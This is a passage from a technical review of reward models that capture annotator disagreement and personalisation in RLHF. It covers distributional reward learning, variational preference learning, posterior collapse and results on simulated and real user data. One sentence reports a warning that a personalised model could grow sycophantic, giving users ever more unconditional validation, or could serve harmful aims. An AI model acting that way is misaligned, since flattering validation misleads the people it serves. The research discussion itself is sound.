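Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show this effect experimentally in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their model also gives each response a normal distribution, and they measure a response's uncertainty by how much its distribution overlaps with those of other responses. They reversed some training labels to simulate inconsistent annotation. The model's uncertainty rose as the share of reversed labels approached 50%, although nobody's preferences had changed. Beyond 50%, it fell as the model became confident in the reversed preferences.

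A narrow spread therefore does not guarantee that the labels are sound. If strain led all annotators to favour consoling responses, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, they might agree more often than before. DPL could then learn a narrower spread without revealing the shift.

Sun and colleagues also found higher uncertainty on mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese or Japanese than on the kind of chat their model was trained on. Their measure thus reflects both inconsistent labels and unfamiliar material, which DPL's designers wanted to keep apart. For some purposes this doesn't matter, because an unreliable score is a reason for caution whatever the cause. When Sun and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty from each reward during reinforcement learning, the chatbot improved for longer before its performance declined. But a developer who wants to serve people with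 different tastes needs to separate those tastes from errors.

Removing careless annotators before training would be difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues found that their measure of inconsistency in PluriHarms varied gradually from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary and might exclude people whose answers varied for good reasons.

There is some evidence that error is not the main cause of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that keep each annotator's separate judgement. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, the researchers attributed most of the disagreements to things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. They identified errors in the responses as a cause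 in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

However, the researchers inferred these causes from the text. Two responses nearly always differ in length or style, so a disagreement caused by a careless click could easily look like a difference in taste.

Developers can still use the spread to decide what to inspect, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades chatbots' responses. Of the 50 prompts the reward model ranked most divisive, 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and eight were ambiguous. On the comply-or-refuse prompts, the benchmark's grader always favoured the response that complied. The benchmark might therefore penalise a chatbot for a reasonable policy of refusing, and people could decide whether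 to keep those prompts.

### How well the spreads match people's ratings

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent a response that half of people love and half hate. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the alternatives are also limited, because a categorical model depends on the number of score levels, and models that predict a fixed set of quantiles can put them in the wrong order. Their model doesn't assume the distribution has any particular shape. It starts with random numbers and removes noise in ten steps to produce a reward, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which together form the predicted distribution.

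The researchers trained the main version on 569,000 examples with scores for attributes such as helpfulness. Scores contain information about how strong a preference is, which comparisons lack. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary least-squares regression on people's utilities recovers the average utility even when context is hidden, but annotators' scores may not measure utility on a common scale.

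Wang and colleagues had only comparisons for a second version, so they made up target rewards that always put the winner 1 point above the loser. The spread in that version can reflect how often similar responses win, but not how much anyone values them.

Wang and colleagues compared the main version's predicted distributions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. For 43% of responses, annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points. They measured the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, it was 0.80 points for their model and 1.03 for a baseline that gave every response the same overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, their model's distance was again smaller, but the baseline did better on the two other measures of fit.

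An average error of 0.80 on a five-level scale is still large, though some of it comes from comparing the predictions with only a few ratings per response. The model's distributions also had several peaks more often when people disagreed:

| Human helpfulness ratings | Predictions with several peaks |
|---|---|
| Differ by at most one point | 37.6% |
| Differ by two points or more | 55.5% |
| Include both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

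So the model detected a real pattern, but it predicted several peaks for more than a third of the responses on which annotators largely agreed, and failed to predict them for more than a third of the polarised ones.

The predicted spread was most useful when the model could skip uncertain comparisons. When the researchers set aside the 30% of helpfulness comparisons with the greatest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. When the model had to judge every comparison, they subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, a mild form of risk aversion, but the gains over the mean alone were at most 0.4 percentage points. The larger improvement in the 2023 experiment came from data in which the researchers had deliberately mixed two conflicting objectives, and from test pairs that set those objectives against each other.

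### One person judges both responses

An annotator has the same income, mood and reading of the instructions when judging both responses in a comparison, so one value of the hidden context z determines both utilities. DPL instead draws the two scores independently, as if a different person had judged each response.

The simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In it, z has two equally likely values. With one, the options 0.9 and 0.8 are worth 1.8 and 1.6, and with the other, both are worth zero.

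| Utility of 0.9 | Utility of 0.8 | Result | Chance with one shared z | Chance with independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 wins | 50% | 25% |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 wins | 0% | 25% |
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 wins | 0% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | Tie | 50% | 25% |

If ties count as half, the true chance of choosing the 0.9 option is 0.75. Drawing the two options' scores independently gives 0.625, even when each option has the right distribution. Training would push the model away from those distributions, because an incorrect pair of distributions that predicted 0.75 would have a lower average penalty on this comparison (0.56 instead of 0.60).

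The error can be larger for responses that resemble each other. Suppose that 60% of people value consolation and 40% dislike it, but everyone slightly prefers the clearer of two consoling replies. If the two scores are drawn independently, the clearer reply is predicted to win only 76% of the time, because in the other 24% of cases someone who values consolation scores the less clear reply and someone who dislikes it scores the clearer one.

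Later models often keep the assumption that the two scores are independent. Sun and colleagues add the scores' variances, and Wang and colleagues sample each response's reward separately. Allowing the scores to be correlated would be more realistic, but *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons do not contain enough information to learn the correlations. In the paper's model, the utilities of all the responses follow a joint normal distribution. For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same pairwise probabilities.

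Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that asking annotators to choose the best of three responses solves this problem. For example, there might be two nearly identical consoling replies and one practical reply, with every pair splitting 50/50. If the three utilities are independent, each reply will be the favourite a third of the time. If the utilities of the consoling replies rise and fall together, the practical reply will be the favourite half of the time and each consoling reply a quarter of the time. Three-way choices can distinguish these situations even though the pairwise results are identical. The researchers also provide an efficient method for estimating the correlations, but developers would need to collect a different kind of data to use it.

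Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler correction that uses ties. They set the correlation ρ between two scores to the share of annotators who marked the pair as a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. The variance of the difference between the scores then becomes

σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b)

If the means differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted chance of choosing the better response rises from 64% with no correlation to 87% with a correlation of 0.9.

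Ties are an imperfect guide to correlation, though. Everyone preferred the clearer of the two consoling replies, so there would be no ties, and the formula would treat the scores as independent when they are almost perfectly correlated. The formula also can't produce a negative correlation, even though a low mood may raise the value of consolation and lower the value of advice. Zhang and colleagues use ρ only during training, because they have no annotator judgments from which to count ties for a new pair of responses.

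They compared their model with the original mean-and-variance method on 500 test pairs from each dataset. The table shows how often each model predicted an annotator's preference and how well it detected strongly divided opinions. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a pair on which annotators agreed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

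| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean-and-variance, independent | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean-and-variance, with correlation | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The original method detected disagreement only slightly better than chance. It was also much worse than the Bradley-Terry model at predicting preferences, although its accuracy had matched the standard model's in the 2023 experiment. The newer model did better on every measure, but the correlation term may not be the reason. Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss and trained the model on ties and on the difference between slight and strong preferences, which the original method ignores. The best detection score on HelpSteer2, 0.65, came from another model, which had no correlation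 term and learned from annotators' scores on a five-point scale.

Another option is to model the two responses as a pair instead of giving each its own distribution. The method in *Judging with Confidence* (2025) predicts the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other. Each annotator h has a probability p_h of choosing the second response, and the model estimates the average of p_h across annotators. Because the method doesn't draw separate scores, it doesn't require the assumption that they are independent.

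This solves the independence problem but does not produce the separate scores that ordinary reinforcement learning uses. The average also does not show whether annotators disagree with one another or each annotator answers inconsistently.

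## How can a reward model infer the hidden variable from past answers?

A reward model can infer something about the hidden variable if it receives several of a person's earlier answers along with the response it scores. Someone who has repeatedly chosen practical advice over consolation will probably do so again, whatever the reason. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train such a model in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, using a method they call variational preference learning (VPL). The method worked well on simulated users whose preferences never changed.

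Beyond the data ordinary reward learning uses, VPL needs only a record of which comparisons came from the same person. It doesn't need the person's name, income or any other personal information. Poddar and colleagues note that developers can easily keep this record when they collect answers in batches.

### A score that depends on z

An ordinary reward model computes a score r(s), where s is a response and its prompt. VPL computes r(s,z), where z is a list of numbers representing the person's hidden context. For any fixed z, the probability of preferring A to B, P(A preferred to B | z), follows the Bradley-Terry model with scores r(A,z) and r(B,z).

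Siththaranjan and colleagues define z so that it determines each choice. VPL leaves some randomness in each answer, so z only has to represent what a person's answers have in common.

Developers decide how many numbers z contains, and training determines what they represent. Poddar and colleagues used between 8 and 32 numbers in simulated control tasks, and 512 or 1,024 for language. One might come to represent a preference for detail, but none is guaranteed to have a meaning people could name.

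In a simplified version of the job example, z is a single number. Suppose the consoling response A scores 1.0 − z and the practical response B scores 0.6 + 0.5z.

| z | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 87% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 20% |

An ordinary reward model would have to use something like the middle row for everyone.

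### Why averaging over z is intractable

During training, developers want to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Because they don't know anyone's z, they need to average the probability of each person's answers over all the values that z could take.

This would be easy if z had only two values. Suppose that 60% of people choose consolation 80% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 20% of the time. A new user chooses advice three times in a row. The probability of this is 0.2³, or 0.008, for someone who usually prefers consolation, and 0.8³, or 0.512, for someone who usually prefers advice. The average over the population is

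0.6 × 0.008 + 0.4 × 0.512 = 0.2096

People who usually prefer advice contribute 0.2048 of the 0.2096 average, so there is a 98% chance (0.2048/0.2096) that the new user is one of them. Developers maximise this same average in training, and they divide by it to obtain the posterior, which is the distribution over z after seeing a person's answers.

When z is a list of continuous numbers, the sum becomes an integral:

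p(answers) = ∫ p(answers | z) p(z) dz

Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution over z before the person has answered anything. VPL uses a normal distribution as the prior. The scores inside the integral come from a neural network, so the integral has no exact formula. Approximating it by trying ten values for each of 512 numbers would mean 10^512 combinations. Developers could draw values of z at random from the prior, but few would fit a particular person's answers well, so the estimate would be very noisy.

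### The encoder and its training objective

VPL avoids the integral by training a second network, the encoder, to estimate the posterior directly from a person's answers. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in z. These define a normal distribution, q(z), that approximates the exact posterior. This approach is called variational inference, which gives VPL its name.

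The version for language models works in four steps:

1. A pretrained language model converts each response and its prompt into a list of numbers. Its parameters stay fixed in this step.
2. A small network combines the lists for the chosen and rejected responses into a summary of that comparison.
3. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each summary, combines the summaries into the mean and standard deviation of z.
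4. The reward model combines a value of z drawn from this distribution with its own representation of a new response, and outputs a score.

Developers train the encoder and the reward model together. They give the encoder several of a person's answers, then ask the reward model to predict that person's answer, y, to another comparison. The objective comes from an inequality:

log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(y | z)] − KL(q ‖ p(z))

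The inequality comes from rewriting the integral for p(y) as the average of p(y | z) × p(z)/q(z) over values of z drawn from q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, which gives the right-hand side. Statisticians call this the evidence lower bound, because raising it guarantees a higher minimum for log p(y). It is much easier to compute than the integral, because a single draw of z gives an estimate of the likelihood term, E_q[log p(y | z)], and the KL divergence between two normal distributions has an exact formula.

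The likelihood term is higher when the encoder extracts information that helps predict the person's next choice. The divergence term penalises the encoder for moving far from the prior. Without this penalty, the encoder could assign each person in the training data a very precise z from only a few answers.

The two terms can conflict. If z is a single number with a standard normal prior, an estimate with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a divergence of 1.04. When the population splits 60/40, predicting without any information about the user gives an average loss of 0.67 per comparison. Even perfect prediction would therefore lower the loss by less than the divergence raises it, and training would push the encoder towards a vaguer estimate.

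Developers can multiply the divergence by a weight, β, to reduce this pressure. In the control tasks, Poddar and colleagues repeatedly cycled β between 0 and 1. For their language experiments, they list a β of 0.0001 on one dataset and 0 on the other, UltraFeedback-P, so the divergence term had no effect on their best-known results. Drawing z away from its mean usually makes predictions worse, so training pushes the spread toward zero, and with β at 0 nothing counteracts this. The UltraFeedback-P results can therefore show that the encoder identifies users, but they are little evidence that its uncertainty estimates are right. A later implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses only the mean during evaluation.

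### One user, from four answers to a score

In the simplified job example, z starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for a new user. At the mean, the reward model predicts a 60% chance that the user will prefer the consoling response.

Suppose the user compares four pairs of responses to other messages. Three times they choose practical instructions over a consoling reply, and once, after a message about a bereavement, they choose the consoling reply. The encoder might output a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. When the user later writes about being turned down for a job, the consoling response scores −0.2 and the practical one 1.2, so the predicted chance that they prefer the consoling response falls to 20%.

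The standard deviation shows how much to trust this prediction. Within one standard deviation of the mean, z ranges from 0.7 to 1.7, and the chance of preferring consolation falls from 34% to 10%. The practical response is the better choice throughout this range. After a single answer, the encoder might instead output a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The chance would then fall from 76% to 18% across the range, so the chatbot would have good reason to ask another question.

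Developers can give z to the policy to personalise the chatbot's behaviour as well as the scores. During training they draw many values of z from the prior, and the policy learns to produce high-scoring behaviour for each one. For a new user, the encoder estimates z from the user's answers, and the policy adapts without further training. Poddar and colleagues trained policies this way only in simulated control tasks, and their language experiments tested only the reward model.

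They also warn that a personalised model could become sycophantic or serve users with harmful aims. A user who always prefers unconditional validation would get more of it. They suggest that designers could specify topics on which the system should not personalise.

### Making scores comparable between users

A policy that learns from many values of z needs rewards of similar size for each, but comparisons do not guarantee this. Poddar and colleagues give the example of two reward functions, one that scores a pair of options 100 and 50 and another that scores them 50 and 0. Both predict the same choice with the same probability.

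This example shows only that scores have no fixed zero, because the difference is 50 in both cases. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions, because larger differences imply more consistent choices. A user's inconsistent answers therefore limit how large the differences get. But if a user never contradicts themselves, larger differences always fit the data better, and their final size depends on details such as the length of training. Even for inconsistent users, large differences might indicate steadier answers rather than stronger feelings.

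If one user's scores range from 0 to 40 and another's from 0 to 4, the first user's preferences will have much more influence on the policy's training. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each raw score with an average win probability:

r′(a,z) = average over b of P(a preferred to b | z)

In the control tasks, b ranged over 1,000 alternatives. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical users who rank the same three responses in the same order. Each response's comparison with itself counts as a 50% win.

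| Response | First user's raw score | Second user's raw score | First user's win probability | Second user's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 40 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Middle | 20 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The gap between the best and worst responses was ten times as large for the first user, but is now only slightly larger. Poddar and colleagues tried simpler corrections in a maze task. Dividing rewards by each user's mean gave badly biased results, while dividing by the largest reward in the dataset worked reasonably well. Win probabilities worked best in the maze, but in a robot arm task they did no better than dividing by the largest reward.

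The new reward is the Borda count for a single value of z, so it also discards information about how strongly a user feels. This does little harm when the encoder has identified the user. In the college-admissions example, including the Pell Grant information has the higher win probability for a low-income student, so the chatbot would include it. But if the encoder gives the student a 20% chance of having a low income, the average win probability is 0.35 for including the information and 0.65 for leaving it out, the same as in the pooled data. A developer who used this average would leave the information out, even though including it has the higher expected utility.

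### Choosing what to ask

Some questions reveal more about z than others. Poddar and colleagues choose questions using mutual information, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about z. If users fall into two equally common groups, identifying a user's group takes 1 bit of information. The table shows how much of that bit a single answer would provide.

| How the groups answer | Group 1 chooses A | Group 2 chooses A | Information |
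|---|---|---|---|
| Both usually choose A | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Both are undecided | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| They usually differ | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| They always differ | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

The last three questions all split the pooled answers evenly, so the pooled split doesn't show which one is worth asking. A reward model conditioned on z can distinguish them because it predicts different answers for different values of z only when the groups answer differently.

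Poddar and colleagues draw random batches of two to eight questions and run the encoder on every possible combination of answers, from 4 for two questions to 256 for eight. They then select the batch with the highest expected information gain, treating every combination as equally likely to simplify the calculation. They do this once, after training, and ask every new user the same questions. Choosing each question based on the previous answer might reduce the number of questions further, but would require more computation for each user.

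In the control tasks, policies performed as well with selected questions as with about twice as many random ones. The difference was larger in the paper's appendix, where about two selected questions performed comparably to about eight random ones. The researchers suggest that the approach could also work for language models, but they did not test this.

### Robots and pets

In the control experiments, simulated users had different goals, and a robot had to infer each user's goal from their comparisons. A user might want the robot to reach a particular coloured spot in a maze, put a box in one of two places, or leave a bowl on the desk rather than the sofa. In the maze, the policy did nearly as well with VPL as a policy that received the user's true goal, but it settled on a wrong goal with ordinary or distributional rewards. VPL also outperformed the other methods with ten goals in the maze,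 and with 100 users who each ranked five locations for the bowl.

In another task, users wanted kitchen objects sorted either by material or by function. VPL identified users more accurately as it received more answers, partly because some objects belonged in the same place under both systems, so answers about them didn't reveal which system a user wanted.

For language, Poddar and colleagues first built a small dataset called Pets. They used GPT-4 to write 100 sentences about each of four animals, then created two simulated users. Both users like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other the reverse. The encoder received one to four of a user's choices between sentences about dogs and cats. Since the users never deviated from their rankings, a single choice was enough to identify the user, and VPL predicted every preference correctly.

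An ordinary reward model predicted 94.9% of preferences across all the animals, but only 63.3% on the dog-and-cat comparisons. The overall figure is high because users disagree only about dogs and cats, one of the six possible pairings. A model that learned the other five and guessed on that one would be right 92% of the time.

### UltraFeedback with simulated users

A harder test used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 pairs of responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Poddar and colleagues created simulated users who each cared about only one of these qualities and always chose the response with the higher score for it. One version of the test, UF-P-2, had one user who preferred helpfulness and another who preferred honesty. The other version, UF-P-4, had one user for each of the four qualities.

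The table shows how often each reward model predicted the simulated user's choice. The figures for GPT-2, the older and smaller model, are averages of three training runs, while those for Llama 2 7B come from a single run.

| Dataset | Language model | Bradley-Terry | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
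| UltraFeedback, two users | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The other models did no better than chance because of how Poddar and colleagues designed the two-user test. They removed every pair on which the users agreed or had no preference. On each remaining pair, a model that gives both users the same scores must be right about one user and wrong about the other. If the test contains both users' answers equally often, such a model is 50% accurate, however well it judges responses. VPL could reach 74.8% only by using information about the user, so its result is good evidence that the encoder worked.

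The result is weaker evidence that the encoder inferred a preference for honesty or helpfulness. The eight answers it received came from a fixed pool of survey pairs, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, and each simulated user always answered a given pair the same way. The encoder could therefore have learned which answers belonged to which user without representing the reasons behind those answers. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on a fixed survey as a limitation and would like future versions to learn from preferences that users express naturally in conversation.

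Most of VPL's remaining errors with two users may have come from the difficulty of judging the responses. When trained on only the honesty user from the four-user dataset, Bradley-Terry reached 77.0% and VPL 77.2%, not far above VPL's 74.8% with two users. The comparison with the two-user result is rough because the pairs were different. The similar one-user scores also suggest that VPL does no harm when there is only one set of preferences to learn.

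With four users, VPL's accuracy was only eight points above the ordinary model's. Some survey answers were less informative here because the researchers removed only pairs on which all four users agreed. If the helpfulness and truthfulness users make the same choice, the model cannot use it to tell them apart. The other three users' preferences may also have been harder to predict than the honesty user's.

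Removing the pairs that users agree on makes the benefit of personalisation look larger than it would across ordinary data. The two-user dataset kept about 4,000 of the original 64,000 pairs, or 6%. If VPL and the ordinary model did equally well on everything else, a 25-point gain on 6% of pairs would raise overall accuracy by only about 1.6 points. Overall accuracy may not be the right measure, though, because personalisation matters when users disagree.

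The simulated users were also much more consistent than people. The honesty user preferred honesty on every pair, whereas the ten chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices three days later. The hidden context in these datasets was always a lasting trait, so the results cannot show how well VPL would infer a mood or any other z that changes. Poddar and colleagues say they built simulated users because no large, realistic dataset of diverse preferences existed. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even on this kind of simulated data, VPL can suffer posterior collapse, in which z carries no information about the user.

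### Combining answers in later models

Later researchers have changed how a model estimates z from answers. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, make the encoder output a separate normal distribution for each answer, then combine the distributions with a fixed formula that weights each mean by 1/σ², so more certain estimates count for more. If one answer suggests a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another suggests 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the combined mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.45.

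Every extra answer narrows the combined estimate, even when it contradicts an earlier one. If two answers give estimates with means of 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. This makes sense if both answers are noisy evidence about one fixed value, but not if the person's preferences changed between them.

Lee and colleagues also limit what the model has to infer about each person. The model learns a set of reward functions that everyone shares, which might represent qualities such as conciseness or formality, and uses the person's estimated distribution to weight them. Someone who has answered only a few questions can then benefit from patterns learned from other people.

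*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) examines whether a single model could instead infer a new person's reward function directly from a few comparisons in its input, as language models learn a task from examples in a prompt.

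## Does inferring a hidden variable work on real people's data?

In two independent comparisons that include real people's judgements, VPL showed no clear advantage over an ordinary reward model. The two models tied on five annotators' choices between summaries. VPL scored lower on comparisons from chatbot users, but the ordinary model had far more training data there. These results don't show whether people have preferences worth inferring, because VPL also failed to distinguish some simulated users who often disagreed with each other and never contradicted themselves.

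### Why a reward model ignores z

VPL can fail through posterior collapse. The encoder, which estimates z from a person's answers, gives everyone nearly the same estimate, and the reward model predicts choices without using it. Kim and Kim found this when they trained VPL with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on simulated users built from UltraFeedback.

They suggest two causes. The first is that the encoder has to compress several comparisons between long texts into one list of numbers, z, and ambiguous feedback makes this harder. If its early estimates are unreliable, the reward model learns to ignore them. Changing z then no longer changes the predictions, so the encoder gets little indication of how to improve. The second is that the reward model reads the full prompt and response, which may be enough to predict most choices regardless of who is choosing.

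Kim and Kim checked for collapse by counting active units, the numbers in z whose estimated mean varies noticeably between users. In the test with four simulated users, VPL had no active units with either language model at any of three values of β, the weight on the divergence term. They also replaced the inferred z with random noise, and a collapsed model's predictions barely changed.

VPL's results with two simulated users were less clear-cut:

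| β | Active units, 3B | Accuracy, 3B | Active units, 8B | Accuracy, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 62.0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 62.4% | 91% | 62.7% |
| 0.00003 | 14% | 62.3% | 91% | 62.5% |

VPL collapsed at the lowest β, where the penalty for moving away from the prior is weakest, so the penalty can't fully explain the collapse. Even with most units active, VPL was no more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model, which scored 62.3% and 62.6%. Active units mean that z varies between users, but that variation doesn't necessarily help predict their choices.

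Poddar and colleagues found a gain of 25 points or more with two simulated users, using older language models, β set to zero, and only pairs on which the users disagreed. A Bradley-Terry model should get about 50% of such pairs right. Kim and Kim's did much better, so their version of the data presumably includes many pairs on which the users agree, which leaves less to gain from identifying the user.

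### An opposite user

Kim and Kim based their remedy on a simple test. They took a user's comparisons, swapped the chosen and rejected response in every pair, and gave the result to the encoder as if it came from a different user with exactly the opposite preferences.

On the Pets dataset, the encoder for the smaller language model learned to give the two users the same standard deviation and means of opposite sign but about equal size. For example, if the real user's mean was 1.2, the opposite user's was about −1.2. This makes sense because the two sets of answers are equally informative but express opposite preferences. With the larger language model, the encoder gave both users the same estimate, so z contained no information about what either of them wanted.

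Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), the method Kim and Kim built on this result, changes VPL in three ways. It adds a penalty to training whose main term is

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap))

where μ and μ_swap are the encoder's means for the user and the opposite user, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. The term is 0 when the means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point in the same direction. A smaller term encourages the two spreads to match.

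SPL also lets z follow a non-normal distribution, by shifting and rescaling z in two successive steps. To control these steps, it separates the information that reverses when the preferences are swapped from the information that stays the same. If the encoder outputs 5 for a user and 1 for the same user with swapped preferences, half the difference (2) reverses and helps set the shift, and half the sum (3) stays the same and helps set the scale. SPL then uses z to adjust the reward model's representation of each response, so that z can have more influence when it is more informative.

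The table shows accuracy with the larger language model, averaged over three training runs.

| Simulated users | Bradley-Terry | DPL | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.7% | 61.0% | 75.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 62.6% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 57.4% | 57.7% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

On Pets, VPL reached 99.7% with the smaller model but only 75.3% with the larger one. That fits the idea that a stronger reward model is more likely to leave z unused, although 75.3% is far enough above Bradley-Terry that z must have helped in at least one run.

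With four users and the larger model, VPL still collapsed when only the new penalty was added, scoring 57.2%. With the other two changes and no penalty, it scored 62.1%, almost the same as the full method. The penalty mattered more with the smaller model, where removing it lowered the score by three points.

Two further tests help show whether SPL would work for real people. Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the preferences at random, and SPL's accuracy with the smaller model fell only from 61.6% to 61.4%. This is encouraging, but people reverse their choices mainly on close calls, not at random. Kim and Kim also gave the encoder two to four answers per user instead of up to eight, which shrank SPL's lead over Bradley-Terry from 4.5 points to 1.2.

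Contrasting each person with an opposite user may also teach the encoder little about how real people differ. If everyone prefers accurate answers to inaccurate ones, each person's opposite prefers inaccurate answers. An encoder could then satisfy the penalty by separating real people from their fictitious opposites, without learning to tell any two real people apart. Kim and Kim's results on simulated users, whose choices came from GPT-4's scores, can't show whether this would happen.

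### Scarce data on separate devices

Collapse may be more likely in federated learning, where each person's data stay on their device and only model updates go to a central server. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* that when a device holds few comparisons, the divergence term outweighs the benefit of better predictions.

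In the earlier example, the estimate of z had a divergence of 1.04. If knowing z turns 60/40 predictions into accurate 80/20 ones, the average loss per answer falls from 0.67 to 0.50. With β at 1, it takes about six answers from the person for the total reduction in loss to match the divergence. With fewer answers, training pushes the estimate of z toward the prior.

Koo and colleagues replace the standard prior with a weighted mixture of the distributions inferred on other devices, and each device learns which others to weight most. A new user's estimate can then move towards a group of similar people with little penalty. The server also sorts devices into clusters and pulls each cluster's z towards a different point to keep the clusters apart.

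One small language model already had strong preferences, so the researchers hid them on about half of the training steps to force the model to rely on z. This addresses the second cause Kim and Kim suggest. Koo and colleagues report that their method beats unpersonalised ones on HH-RLHF. People made the comparisons in that dataset, but the devices differ mainly because of the split between helpfulness and harmlessness, which the original developers assigned.

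### Hundreds of chatbot users

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* tests VPL on comparisons by real users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The researchers kept people with at least five comparisons, then selected prompts that seemed suitable for personalisation and pairs on which five language models disagreed. This left 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a median of seven comparisons each, and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22. The PRISM comparisons are less informative than the same number of independent ones would be, because the typical participant produced them in only five conversations.

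The researchers' own method describes a user in words instead of numbers. A language model guesses why the user made each choice, and the method keeps sets of guesses that help predict the user's other choices. The model then writes a short description of the user, called a persona, and uses it with some of the user's past choices to judge new responses.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
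|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 54.2% | 53.7% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge with persona and past choices | 54.8% | 61.6% | 52.1% | 55.2% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

PAL, another personalised reward model, represents each user as a blend of a few typical users. VPL did better than PAL on PRISM and worse on Chatbot Arena, where the margin of error was nearly six points for both. VPL's Chatbot Arena score with the 8B model was not clearly better than guessing.

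The Bradley-Terry model scored highest in every column, but it had more training data. It doesn't need several answers from each person, so the researchers trained it on the unfiltered datasets, which had about 23,000 training comparisons for Chatbot Arena and 44,000 for PRISM. They trained VPL on the filtered data, which had only 23 training users for Chatbot Arena and 280 for PRISM. VPL's deficit of 3 to 13 points therefore combines the effects of personalisation and of less training data.

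A fairer test is to add personas to the Bradley-Terry model. Across three language models and both datasets, this changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points, all within the margin of error. But many of the training comparisons had no persona because they came from people with too few answers. On Chatbot Arena, only 18% of the training comparisons had a persona.

The personas contained some information about their users. Before starting, PRISM participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. With the largest model, GPT-4o-mini rated 56% of personas a strong match for their own user's statement, compared with 46% to 47% for a randomly chosen user's, so most of what made a persona match would also have matched other users.

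### Five annotators and thousands of answers

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. Only TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, contains real people's choices. From it they used the five annotators who had made the most judgements, who supplied up to 35,000 training comparisons, or thousands each. The users in the other two datasets, Personal-LLM and P-SOUPS, are simulated and perfectly consistent.

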